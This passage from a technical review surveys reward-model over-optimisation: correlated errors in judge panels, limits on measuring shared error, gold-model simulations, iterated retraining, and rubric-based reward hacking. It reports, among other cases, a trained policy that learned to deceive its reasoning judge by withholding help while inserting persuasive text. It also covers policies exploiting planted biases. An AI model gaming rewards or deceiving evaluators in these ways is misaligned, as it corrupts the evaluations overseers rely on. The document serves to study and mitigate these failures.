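which comes to 1.6 here. Adding judges of the same kind can never bring it above 1/ρ, or 2. For a real panel of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral, Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5. They also cite an analysis by Guneet Kohli (2026), in which nine LLM judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

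The worked example fits this formula. C and U each have a variance of 0.5, so the total error has a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the error of another judge of the same type. If the first method replaces its reward model with the average of four such judges, best-of-16 sampling raises true quality by 1.39 instead of 1.25. The shared error of the chosen responses also rises, from 0.62 to 0.69, because averaging leaves less private noise to affect the choice. The related evaluator therefore overstates the gain by slightly more than before.

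Using the panel as the evaluator doesn't help either if all its members share C with the training reward. Averaging shrinks only V, which doesn't bias the result, so the panel's average reading is still 1.87, with less scatter around it.

Afrin and Shihab also put a limit on how far selection can mislead. Let v be the variance of the panel's averaged error, let K be the number of candidate responses, and suppose that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For any positive number λ, e^(λ × largest error) is at most the sum of e^(λ × error) over all K candidates. The average of each term in that sum is at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

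average of the largest error ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2

The right-hand side is smallest when λ = √(2 log K / v), where it equals √(2v log K). On average, the panel can't overstate the quality of its chosen response by more than this, apart from any fixed offset for the prompt.

With v = 0.625, the limit is 1.86 for 16 candidates and 2.63 for 256, so squaring the number of candidates raises it by about 40%. The actual overstatement can be much smaller than this limit. It is 0.87 in the normal example with four judges and 16 candidates, and it never exceeded 56% of the limit in the researchers' simulations. With heavy-tailed errors, the faster growth that Zhang and colleagues derived applies instead.

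Afrin and Shihab used up to five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Averaging all five models' scores led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated quality less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores reliably beat the average. The small model solved only 3% of the problems, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to stronger models.

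### What the judges' scores cannot reveal

If shared error does the damage, it would be useful to measure it by comparing the judges with one another. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is impossible without further assumptions. Write judge j's score for a response, leaving out prompt offsets, as

score_j = q + e_j

Now choose any quantity h that varies from response to response and averages zero for the prompt. Add h to the quality q and subtract it from every judge's error:

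score_j = (q + h) + (e_j − h)

The shared error has changed by h, but all the scores, and therefore all statistics computed from them, are the same as before.

Suppose five judges all give long answers an extra point. People may really find those answers one point better, or all five judges may overrate length by a point. The scores would be the same either way, so collecting more responses or adding more judges that also give the extra point would not show which explanation is right.

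Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor indicator of how accurate their average is, because it measures private errors, which averaging reduces anyway. If the judges have a shared error of variance 0.5 and no private errors, they agree perfectly but all make the same errors. Their average may be excellent even when large, independent private errors make them disagree constantly.

The same limit applies to the two scores in the worked example. We can calculate from the covariance of P and E that Var(Q) and Var(C) add up to 1.5, but not whether they are 1 and 0.5 or 1.5 and 0. In the second case, the reported gain of 1.87 would be entirely real.

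### Two outside measures of quality

To separate quality from shared error, researchers need information from outside the panel, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. The usual practice is to treat one stronger judge as the truth and subtract its scores from the panel's. But if the anchor has an error with variance τ², that error enters every difference and looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. In a simulation where the true variance of the panel's error was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.63 when τ² was 1. The estimate of 1.5 effective judges has this weakness because it relied on a single held-out reward model.

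Their remedy uses two anchors. Subtract each anchor's scores from the panel's average, and take the covariance of the two sets of differences:

Cov(panel − anchor 1, panel − anchor 2) = Var(panel error)

In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 however noisy the anchors were. The equation holds only if the anchors' errors average zero for each prompt and are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's error.

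The last condition is the hardest to meet, because an anchor may well share the judges' bias. Suppose that the four-judge panel and both anchors contain the shared error C in full. C then cancels from both differences, and the method returns only the variance of the averaged private errors, 0.125. The panel's true error variance is 0.625, five times as large.

Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer checker and a held-out judge. This is feasible for mathematics, but open-ended chat has no answer checker. When they compared two held-out reward models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models was a bad measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Human ratings are a better candidate. If quality means the average opinion of some population,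 two people who are drawn at random from that population and rate separately would meet the conditions.

Such a check would need a great many ratings. On GSM8K, Afrin and Shihab tried to turn the estimate into a guaranteed limit on the panel's error, using 80 pairs of responses. The median estimate of the variance was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61. In all 855 combinations of panel, scoring rule and number of candidates they tried, the limit was no tighter than the one already guaranteed by the range of the scores. They calculate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs.

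## Simulations in which a model stands in for human judgement

Measuring shared error requires an independent measure of quality, and people can't supply one for every stage of every training run. In simulations, researchers instead treat the scores of a large reward model or LLM judge, the *gold model*, as the truth. The gold model chooses between pairs of responses, and researchers train a weaker reward model, the *proxy*, on those choices, as they would normally train one on human choices. They then optimise a policy against the proxy's score, using reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and evaluate its responses with the gold model along the way.

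Gold scores require only computing time, so researchers can measure the gap between proxy and gold scores at hundreds of points while holding everything else fixed. But these simulations can't show whether people agree with the gold model. The proxy learns the gold model's mistakes along with its good judgements, and both count as quality in the simulation.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

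Gao and colleagues established the design in 2022. Their gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score as better. The researchers set aside a tenth for validation and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters.

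As optimisation went on, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. Two formulas fit the gold scores:

R(d) = d (α − β d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the policy's average gold score, counted from the starting policy's average, in units of the gold scores' standard deviation. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The coefficient α sets the gain per unit of distance before any losses, and β sets how quickly losses build up. The researchers estimated both from the data, and the values depend on the optimisation method and the proxy. (The second formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.)

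The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Doubling the distance quadruples the KL divergence. If quality peaked at best-of-32, where the divergence is 2.5, the formula would put the policy back at its starting quality at a divergence of 10, or about 60,000 draws. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the divergence is 7.4 times as large.

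Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results for up to 1,000 draws, a divergence of about 6. They then extended the experiment to 60,000 draws, a divergence of about 10, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. They found no equally good formula for the proxy's scores, which are the only scores a developer without a gold model has.

These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, the gold score can rise and fall as the number of draws grows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from ten draws picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 to 1,000 draws it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, which scored 0.55. The simulation therefore counts the pothole answer as better than the sponge, though few people would agree.

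### Proxy size, data and the KL penalty

The gold score peaked higher with larger proxies. Under reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size and vary only β, which fell smoothly as proxies grew. The main effect of a larger proxy was therefore that the gold score began to fall later.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. The average validation loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Random guessing would give 0.693. The researchers suspected that proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, however they had reached that loss, and found weak evidence for this. Later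 experiments with LLM judges found clear exceptions.

Increasing the policy's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters did not make it exploit the proxy faster. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same size.

At any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold score as policies trained without one, so the penalty worked like early stopping. But it raised the proxy score at that divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

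The rise and fall has since appeared in different set-ups. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reproduces Gao and colleagues' results qualitatively with open models, and its main experiments use proxies trained on labels with 25% noise. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy's score kept rising to 72%.

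### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. Suppose that the gold scores of all possible responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A dataset of M comparisons tells the policy which responses are good, and the policy may move at most a KL divergence of K from its starting point. Any given response suits a new prompt with probability p. The gain in average gold score then satisfies

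gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The smaller of the two quantities in the braces sets the limit. Choosing the best of N candidates produces a divergence of at most log N and a gain of at most σ√(2 log N), which suggests where the K limit comes from. The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-designed dataset and proxy can come within a constant factor of the limit, even with noisy labels.

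Extra data bring sharply diminishing returns. If the comparisons cover 100 responses that suit a prompt, doubling the largest possible gain would require covering about 100 million, because the logarithm has to quadruple. The formula also suggests that the divergence budget should grow roughly as log(pM), since a smaller budget leaves information unused and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The formula doesn't describe the fall in gold score after the peak, because the proof uses an ideal proxy, which estimates each response's gold score as well as the data allow. Optimising that proxy never lowers the expected gold score, but trained proxies fall short of the ideal.

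To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

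A line in log M also fit well, explaining 99.0% of the variation, so the fit does not single out the square root. The two curves have nearly the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Statistical tests did favour √(log M) with the larger proxies and noise-free labels. When the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels, the trend held but the fit was weaker, and log M did slightly better for the smallest proxy. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates ideal reinforcement learning. They did not train any policies, and they leave that and human preferences to later work.

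### Retraining the proxy

If the proxy fails on responses unlike those it learned from, an obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. Suppose that k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same throughout. The total gain is then

k × (d/k) × [ α − β log(d/k) ] = d (α − β log d + β log k)

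Retraining over k rounds adds β d log k compared with a single round over the same distance. The second round adds 0.69 βd and the fourth only 0.29 βd, so each extra round adds less even under these favourable assumptions.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment in AlpacaFarm, a public RLHF simulator. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, their policy 410 million and their proxies 70 or 160 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose between them, and a newly trained proxy supplied the reward for the next run of reinforcement learning.

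The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but for most versions of the method the gains faded after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Training each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. The first-round policy's gold score fell below the starting model's once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at that divergence, whichever way the data were combined.

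The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. The most reliable approach was to discard the previous policy and restart from the original model. When the researchers kept training the same policy, it over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. This is a problem for Gao and colleagues' formula, which assumes that each round continues from where the last one stopped. An improved proxy apparently doesn't reliably undo what a policy learned from a poor one.

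Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high divergence, even in the later rounds where the averages were close. A small gap between average scores can therefore hide larger differences on individual responses, including the high-scoring ones that training favours most.

### Judges that learned the gold model's reasoning

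In the simulations described so far, a falling gold score shows that the policy is exploiting its proxy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the gold score kept rising even though the policy's responses were useless.

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before answering, as their gold model. It scored responses from 0 to 9 for how well they followed the user's instruction. As proxies, they trained two kinds of Qwen3 judge. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. Reasoning judges, mostly with 4 or 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold model's written reasoning and scores, and were then rewarded for scoring close to the gold model. The researchers used each judge to train three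 policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning.

Non-reasoning judges produced the familiar pattern, in which most policies ended up with nearly the maximum score from the judge that trained them, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

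Policies trained with reasoning judges also reached nearly the maximum score from their own judges, and this time the gold score rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read more than 100 of the Llama policy's responses and found that it had learned to deceive the judge. Every one withheld the help the user had asked for and included text meant to persuade a judge that withholding it was right. The gold model's instructions already contained rules against such tricks, because the team had seen some in earlier trials. Adding rules aimed at this strategy didn't help.

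The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's responses with those of a baseline model. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama policy trained by the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama policy, trained by a reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs, also relied on deceptive responses. It scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

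GPT-4.1 differs from the gold model in its training, its instructions and how it compares responses, so a second evaluator can fail even when it looks quite separate from the first. But both are OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show how well the trick would work on judges from other developers. The two Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark.

### What the gold model's reasoning contributed

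Liu and colleagues then varied how the judges learned. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold model on a fixed set of responses (100 is perfect agreement) and its policies' final gold scores.

| Judge | Agreement with gold | Gold scores of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gold's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gold's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
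| 4B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, learned from scores only | 86.0 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics written by gold | 89.7 | Low |

A judge's agreement with the gold model does not predict how good the resulting policies are. The judge with the highest agreement, 89.7, produced policies that collapsed, while a much smaller judge with 85.9 produced policies that the gold model rated highly. The successful judges had all imitated the gold model's reasoning. When judges learned from shorter versions of that reasoning, averaging about 40 or 200 tokens instead of nearly 1,000, their policies scored lower on average.

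One explanation is that a judge that learns to reason like the gold model also picks up its weaknesses. In the statistical model, this means that error once private to the judge becomes shared with the gold model. A policy optimized to exploit the judge's errors will then exploit the gold model's errors too.

A study with the opposite result fits this explanation. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning first. They compared proxies that also answered directly with proxies that reasoned first. The reasoning proxies agreed with the gold model more often at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Yet the direct-answer proxies produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

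In both studies, the gold model gave its highest ratings to policies trained with proxies that worked the same way it did. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning proxies learned only from verdicts, with no gold reasoning to imitate, like the judges that failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the direct-answer proxies may have benefited from sharing the gold model's preferences, though they did not test this. The two studies also differ in their tasks and training algorithms, so the pattern is only suggestive. When a larger Qwen3 model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred those from the policies trained with direct-answer proxies in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of the settings used for that comparison, 94% of the stories from the policy trained with a direct-answer proxy began with the same line, so a high gold rating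 did not require much variety.

### Planting a bias in the judge

When a proxy learns from a gold model, nobody knows in advance what its flaws will be. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put a known flaw in deliberately. Their training reward was

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b

An LLM judge, Qwen3.5-27B, used a rubric to assign the clean score. The same model, with different instructions, set b to 1 if the response had a chosen irrelevant feature and to 0 if it didn't. The average gap between the two scores measures how often the policy uses the feature. For instance, a gap of 0.4 means that 80% of its responses have it.

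Wang and colleagues tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format) in two areas, instruction following and health advice. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations. It did not learn to use blessings in instruction following or the fixed format in health advice, perhaps because it seldom produced them by chance.

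Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, depending on how often the feature occurred in good responses early in training. In instruction following, the favoured words were slightly more common in good responses than in bad ones, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was more common in bad responses, and exploitation of it began only at step 478. Training that reinforces good responses also reinforces the features that accompany them, so the biases hardest to tell from quality are the first that a policy finds.

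The researchers then tested the policies on outside benchmarks. These are the results for the ones trained on instruction following:

| Policy | IFBench (instruction following) | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Trained without a planted bias | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Bias towards particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Bias towards self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
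| Bias towards a fixed format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The self-praising policy did worst on IFBench, almost ten points behind the policy trained without a bias, but it had the highest score on Arena-Hard. In health advice, the policy that had learned to add blessings scored 43.2 on HealthBench, against 47.4 without a bias, while the two were level on Arena-Hard at 10.7 and 10.6. The self-praising health policy fell on both benchmarks, so Arena-Hard scores did reflect some of the damage.

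Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's LLM judge favors some of the planted habits. They didn't test this, and there are more mundane explanations. A policy may get worse at the task it trained on but not at the general requests in Arena-Hard, and differences of a point or two at such low scores could be noise. Whatever the cause, anyone who checked these policies only on Arena-Hard would have missed most of the damage.

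### Gold models and people

A simulation's gold score is only as good as the gold model's agreement with people, and researchers seldom check that agreement on the responses that matter. Raychev and colleagues' gold model was trained on votes for stories posted to Reddit, and it picked the story with more votes in 79% of new pairs. People wrote those stories, and nobody tested the gold model against human readers on stories from optimised policies, which might be very different.

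*AlpacaFarm* (2023), the paper that introduced the simulator, compares simulated feedback with human feedback more broadly. Its simulated annotators agreed well with people and shared some of their biases, including a preference for longer answers and lists. Training on their feedback also reproduced over-optimisation. But the simulated annotators had biases of their own, and the best training settings differed between simulated and human feedback. Simulations may therefore predict the general shape of a curve more reliably than the point at which to stop training.

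A stronger gold model doesn't remove the problem if it judges by the same criteria as the proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had an LLM judge score medical and scientific answers against rubrics during training. As a reference, they used a panel of three leading models from different developers. The panel members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy increasingly won credit it hadn't earned. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% at the start of training to 65% by the end. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the training judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

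The stronger judge had solved most of the problem as measured by the rubrics. But when Mahmoud and colleagues had strong LLM judges compare whole answers without a rubric, the judges preferred the model from before training. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. The panel could not detect those losses when grading with the same rubrics used in training.

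## Experiments with evaluators trained on separate data

A developer who has human comparisons but no gold model can divide the comparisons into two parts and train a reward model on each. One model then serves as the training reward and the other as the evaluator. How much this helps depends on where the training reward's errors come from. The evaluator shouldn't share errors caused by chance patterns in the training reward's comparisons, but it probably will share errors that come from the labellers' habits or the pretrained network.

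### Anthropic's split of the comparisons

Bai and colleagues ran the first full test of this kind on chatbots. They split their comparisons in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other, at each of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, policies of all seven sizes optimised the largest train model. In the other, each policy optimised the train model of its own size. All seven test models scored every policy throughout training, which gave 49 evaluations per set.

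The train and test scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the test model gave lower scores than the train model. If both models had only normally distributed errors, the test score would have lagged by the same proportion from the start. The late gap therefore suggests that the policy had reached responses on which the train model made larger errors than before.

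Small reward models seemed easier to exploit, because policies that optimised them eventually got poor scores from the largest test model. The larger test models also separated strong policies from weak ones more sharply, which Bai and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. This second inference is weaker, because a reward model that spreads its scores more widely would produce the same pattern, and the researchers had aligned the models' average scores but not their spreads.

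Both models could easily fail on the same responses, as Bai and colleagues warned. The same crowdworkers, following the same instructions, produced both halves of the data, and language models of a single size wrote almost all the responses. If a policy found a kind of response that was rare in one half, it was probably rare in the other too. The researchers also capped responses in these runs at 32 tokens, so the experiment could not show whether both models would reward a long, padded answer.

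### The check against crowdworkers

For a more rigorous test, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy from several points in training. The workers talked to two snapshots at once and chose the better reply at every turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, and converted the reward model's scores into the same units to see what it had predicted.

The crowdworkers did find the later snapshots more helpful, but by much less than the reward model had predicted. Bai and colleagues considered three explanations:

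- The reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, whereas in the crowdworkers' test the snapshots wrote every reply in the conversation themselves.
- Score gaps may not add up. If A scores two points above B, and B two points above C, the formula predicts that people will choose A over C 98% of the time, and the true figure may be lower.
- The reward model may simply have overrated the trained policy's replies.

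To separate these explanations, the researchers had the reward model score the conversations that the crowdworkers had held. Its predictions moved much closer to the workers' judgments, so the change in conversations explained a large part of the discrepancy. The researchers then recomputed the Elo scores using only which reply the reward model preferred, not by how much, and this made little difference. The rest of the discrepancy came from the reward model and people disagreeing about the same replies.

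This check used the training reward model, not a held-out one. Bai and colleagues didn't report crowdworker ratings of the policies from the split experiment, so the two results can't be combined. The test model's scores were lower than the train model's, but it isn't known how much of the gap between the train model's scores and human opinion this difference accounts for.

Training the evaluator on later comparisons has limited benefit. Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons from successively better policies and trained a final reward model on all of them. On new pairs, it picked the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time when early models had written the replies, 70% when the replies came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Its training data included all three kinds of replies, but good replies are harder to tell apart.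 An evaluator is therefore likely to be least accurate on the best policies, which are the ones developers most want to compare.

### A different random start

The two halves of Anthropic's experiment also shared their pretraining data. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this made the two reward models too similar and understated the problem, so they varied the pretraining. They pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the sample of text it learns from. They fine-tuned each of the five on the same preference data five times, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size.

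The 25 models performed almost identically on ordinary test data. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, their accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% on assistant dialogues, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. They disagreed much more when one of them was used to select responses. When one model picked the best of n responses, the others scored its choice lower than it did, and models with a different pretraining seed scored it lower still. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. These differences remained in larger models.

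Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. During training on the summary task, Eisenstein and colleagues repeatedly sampled five summaries per post and checked whether pairs of reward models ranked them in the same order. Agreement fell as training went on, especially with a weak KL penalty, and it was lowest between models with different pretraining seeds.

Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produces some variety, but the resulting evaluator is too generous. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, and the models' scores for a single correct answer about who created Superman varied widely. But a score for one answer includes the arbitrary prompt offset, so the rankings that Eisenstein and colleagues compared are better evidence of real disagreement.

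Eisenstein and colleagues also used this variety in training. They averaged the scores of five reward models and selected summaries by the average. They then used a larger reward model to compare the selected summaries with those of the starting policy. Summaries selected with a single reward model won 85.3% of these comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for five models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for five with different pretraining seeds.

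The researchers repeated the comparison using PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, as the judge, and both kinds of panel still beat single reward models. The advantage of different pretraining seeds was clear for summaries but not statistically significant for dialogues. PaLM 2's judgments also showed more over-optimisation after reinforcement learning, with win rates that fell as policies moved further from their starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the training reward can overrate the result. PaLM 2 differed from the larger reward model in more than its labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, but the error was in the direction the theory of shared errors predicts.

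### Exploits that fool the whole panel

Some exploits worked on every reward model. In one task, the reward models scored summaries of news articles for factual consistency, and the policy learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer figures to get wrong. Policies trained against each of the five reward models did this, as did the policy trained against their average. Each reward model would have given high scores to the policies trained against the others, even though their summaries left out useful information, such as how many people were affected.

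In the dialogue task, the policy exploited the reward models by answering in lists. About 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists, and they were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. After reinforcement learning against the five-model average, about half the policy's responses were lists. The same happened with three of the five models individually. A simple preference for lists in the labels therefore doesn't explain why the models gave lists high rewards.

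Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree usefully about borderline responses but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from their training data. Optimisation pushes the policy towards those distant responses. As the formula for correlated panels implies, averaging can't correct an error that all the models in an ensemble share, and using another such model as the evaluator can't correct it either.

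Models from different developers may do no better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the training reward was the average verdict of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, on solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose at first, but with longer training the average verdict kept improving while the share of correct answers fell. This evidence is limited because the Qwen evaluator was the policy itself, which changed during training, and because an average can rise without every evaluator misjudging the solutions. But the other three evaluators were separate models with fixed weights, and including them did not prevent the failure.

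### The same test on two datasets

Splitting the data can also be tested without reinforcement learning. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons. A small language model generated n responses (up to 256) to each of 100 prompts, the first reward model picked the best one, and the second scored that choice. The gap between the two models' scores shows how much of the first model's score depended on the particular comparisons in its training data.

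Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Featurization*, ran this test on two public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains responses written by language models. SHP contains answers written by people, with other people's preferences between them. On HH-RLHF the gap was small and appeared only when the first model chose from many responses. On SHP it was clear once the model chose from about four or more. A reward model's apparent robustness can therefore depend on the dataset, even when the procedure is almost the same. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that SHP's preferences vary so much that a flexible model picks up noise.

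These reward models used a linear formula to combine GPT-4's ratings into a score, instead of using an ordinary reward network. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 10 on a set of features, such as whether it was clearly structured. Go and colleagues used 14 features chosen by hand, while Bravansky and colleagues later used a language model to propose features. The table shows how often each formula agreed with human preferences on test data, and how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the response the formula selected to another drawn at random from the same batch.

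| Features in the formula | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, chosen by hand | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| 5, automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| 14, automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| 50, automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

On SHP, the formula with 50 features was the most accurate on test data but the worst at selecting responses. The formula with five features was the least accurate, but it had the smallest gap between its two versions and selected better responses than the formula with 50. The gap was a better guide to selection quality than accuracy here, but it was imperfect, because the formula with 14 automatic features selected the best responses without having the smallest gap. The judge was also closely related to the model that had rated the features.

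A small gap can come from the design of the reward model. In an extreme case, two reward models that only counted words would agree perfectly on any data. Go and colleagues compared their 14-feature formulas with a standard reward network and found a much larger gap for the network. They attribute the difference to the formulas having few parameters, which leaves little room to fit accidents of the data. But both versions of a formula also take their ratings from the same language model. If that model overrates the factual accuracy of confident answers, both versions make the same mistake and no gap appears.

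Go and colleagues therefore looked for outside evidence by having Claude 2 compare the responses each reward model selected with random ones. On HH-RLHF, the more stable reward model, the formula that used Flan-T5's ratings, won 74.2% of the time, while the standard network, built on the same Flan-T5 model, won 58.8%. On SHP, they won 58.0% and 56.4% of the time, a difference well within the margin of error.

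### Retraining on known exploits

Once developers know how a policy exploits its reward model, they can collect comparisons that target those exploits and train again. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried this with a chatbot for mental health counselling. Their original reward model was trained on about 30,000 examples based on clinical psychologists' judgements. They used MindEval as an outside measure. In this benchmark, one language model plays a patient and another rates the chatbot's side of the conversation from 1 to 6.

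With the original reward model, the training reward rose throughout, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. Two other LLM judges rated the same conversations and found the same decline. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay", which had hardly occurred at the start. In a parallel run with penalties for such habits, a language model read samples of the replies and described 20 behaviours that the reward model seemed to reward, including asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind a simple exercise.

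Baldo and colleagues then built about 15,000 new pairs. In each pair, the preferred reply showed none of the 20 behaviours and had a high score from the original reward model, while the rejected reply showed at least one. They added these pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original model.

When a policy was trained against the new reward model, its MindEval score rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing, as had happened with the first policy. The researchers searched for exploits again and found 15, which they describe as "mostly different" from the original 20. One was to end a conversation with a curt reply such as "Night." Many of the original exploits had made replies longer, so the new pairs may have taught the reward model to overvalue brevity.

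The published lists overlap more than "mostly different" suggests. Both include asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before asking anything, and explaining clinical reasons at length. The new pairs apparently failed to remove some of the faults they targeted. They also contained no new human judgement, because a language model identified the faults and the original reward model helped choose the preferred replies. Any error of the original model that was not among the 20 could pass into its successor.

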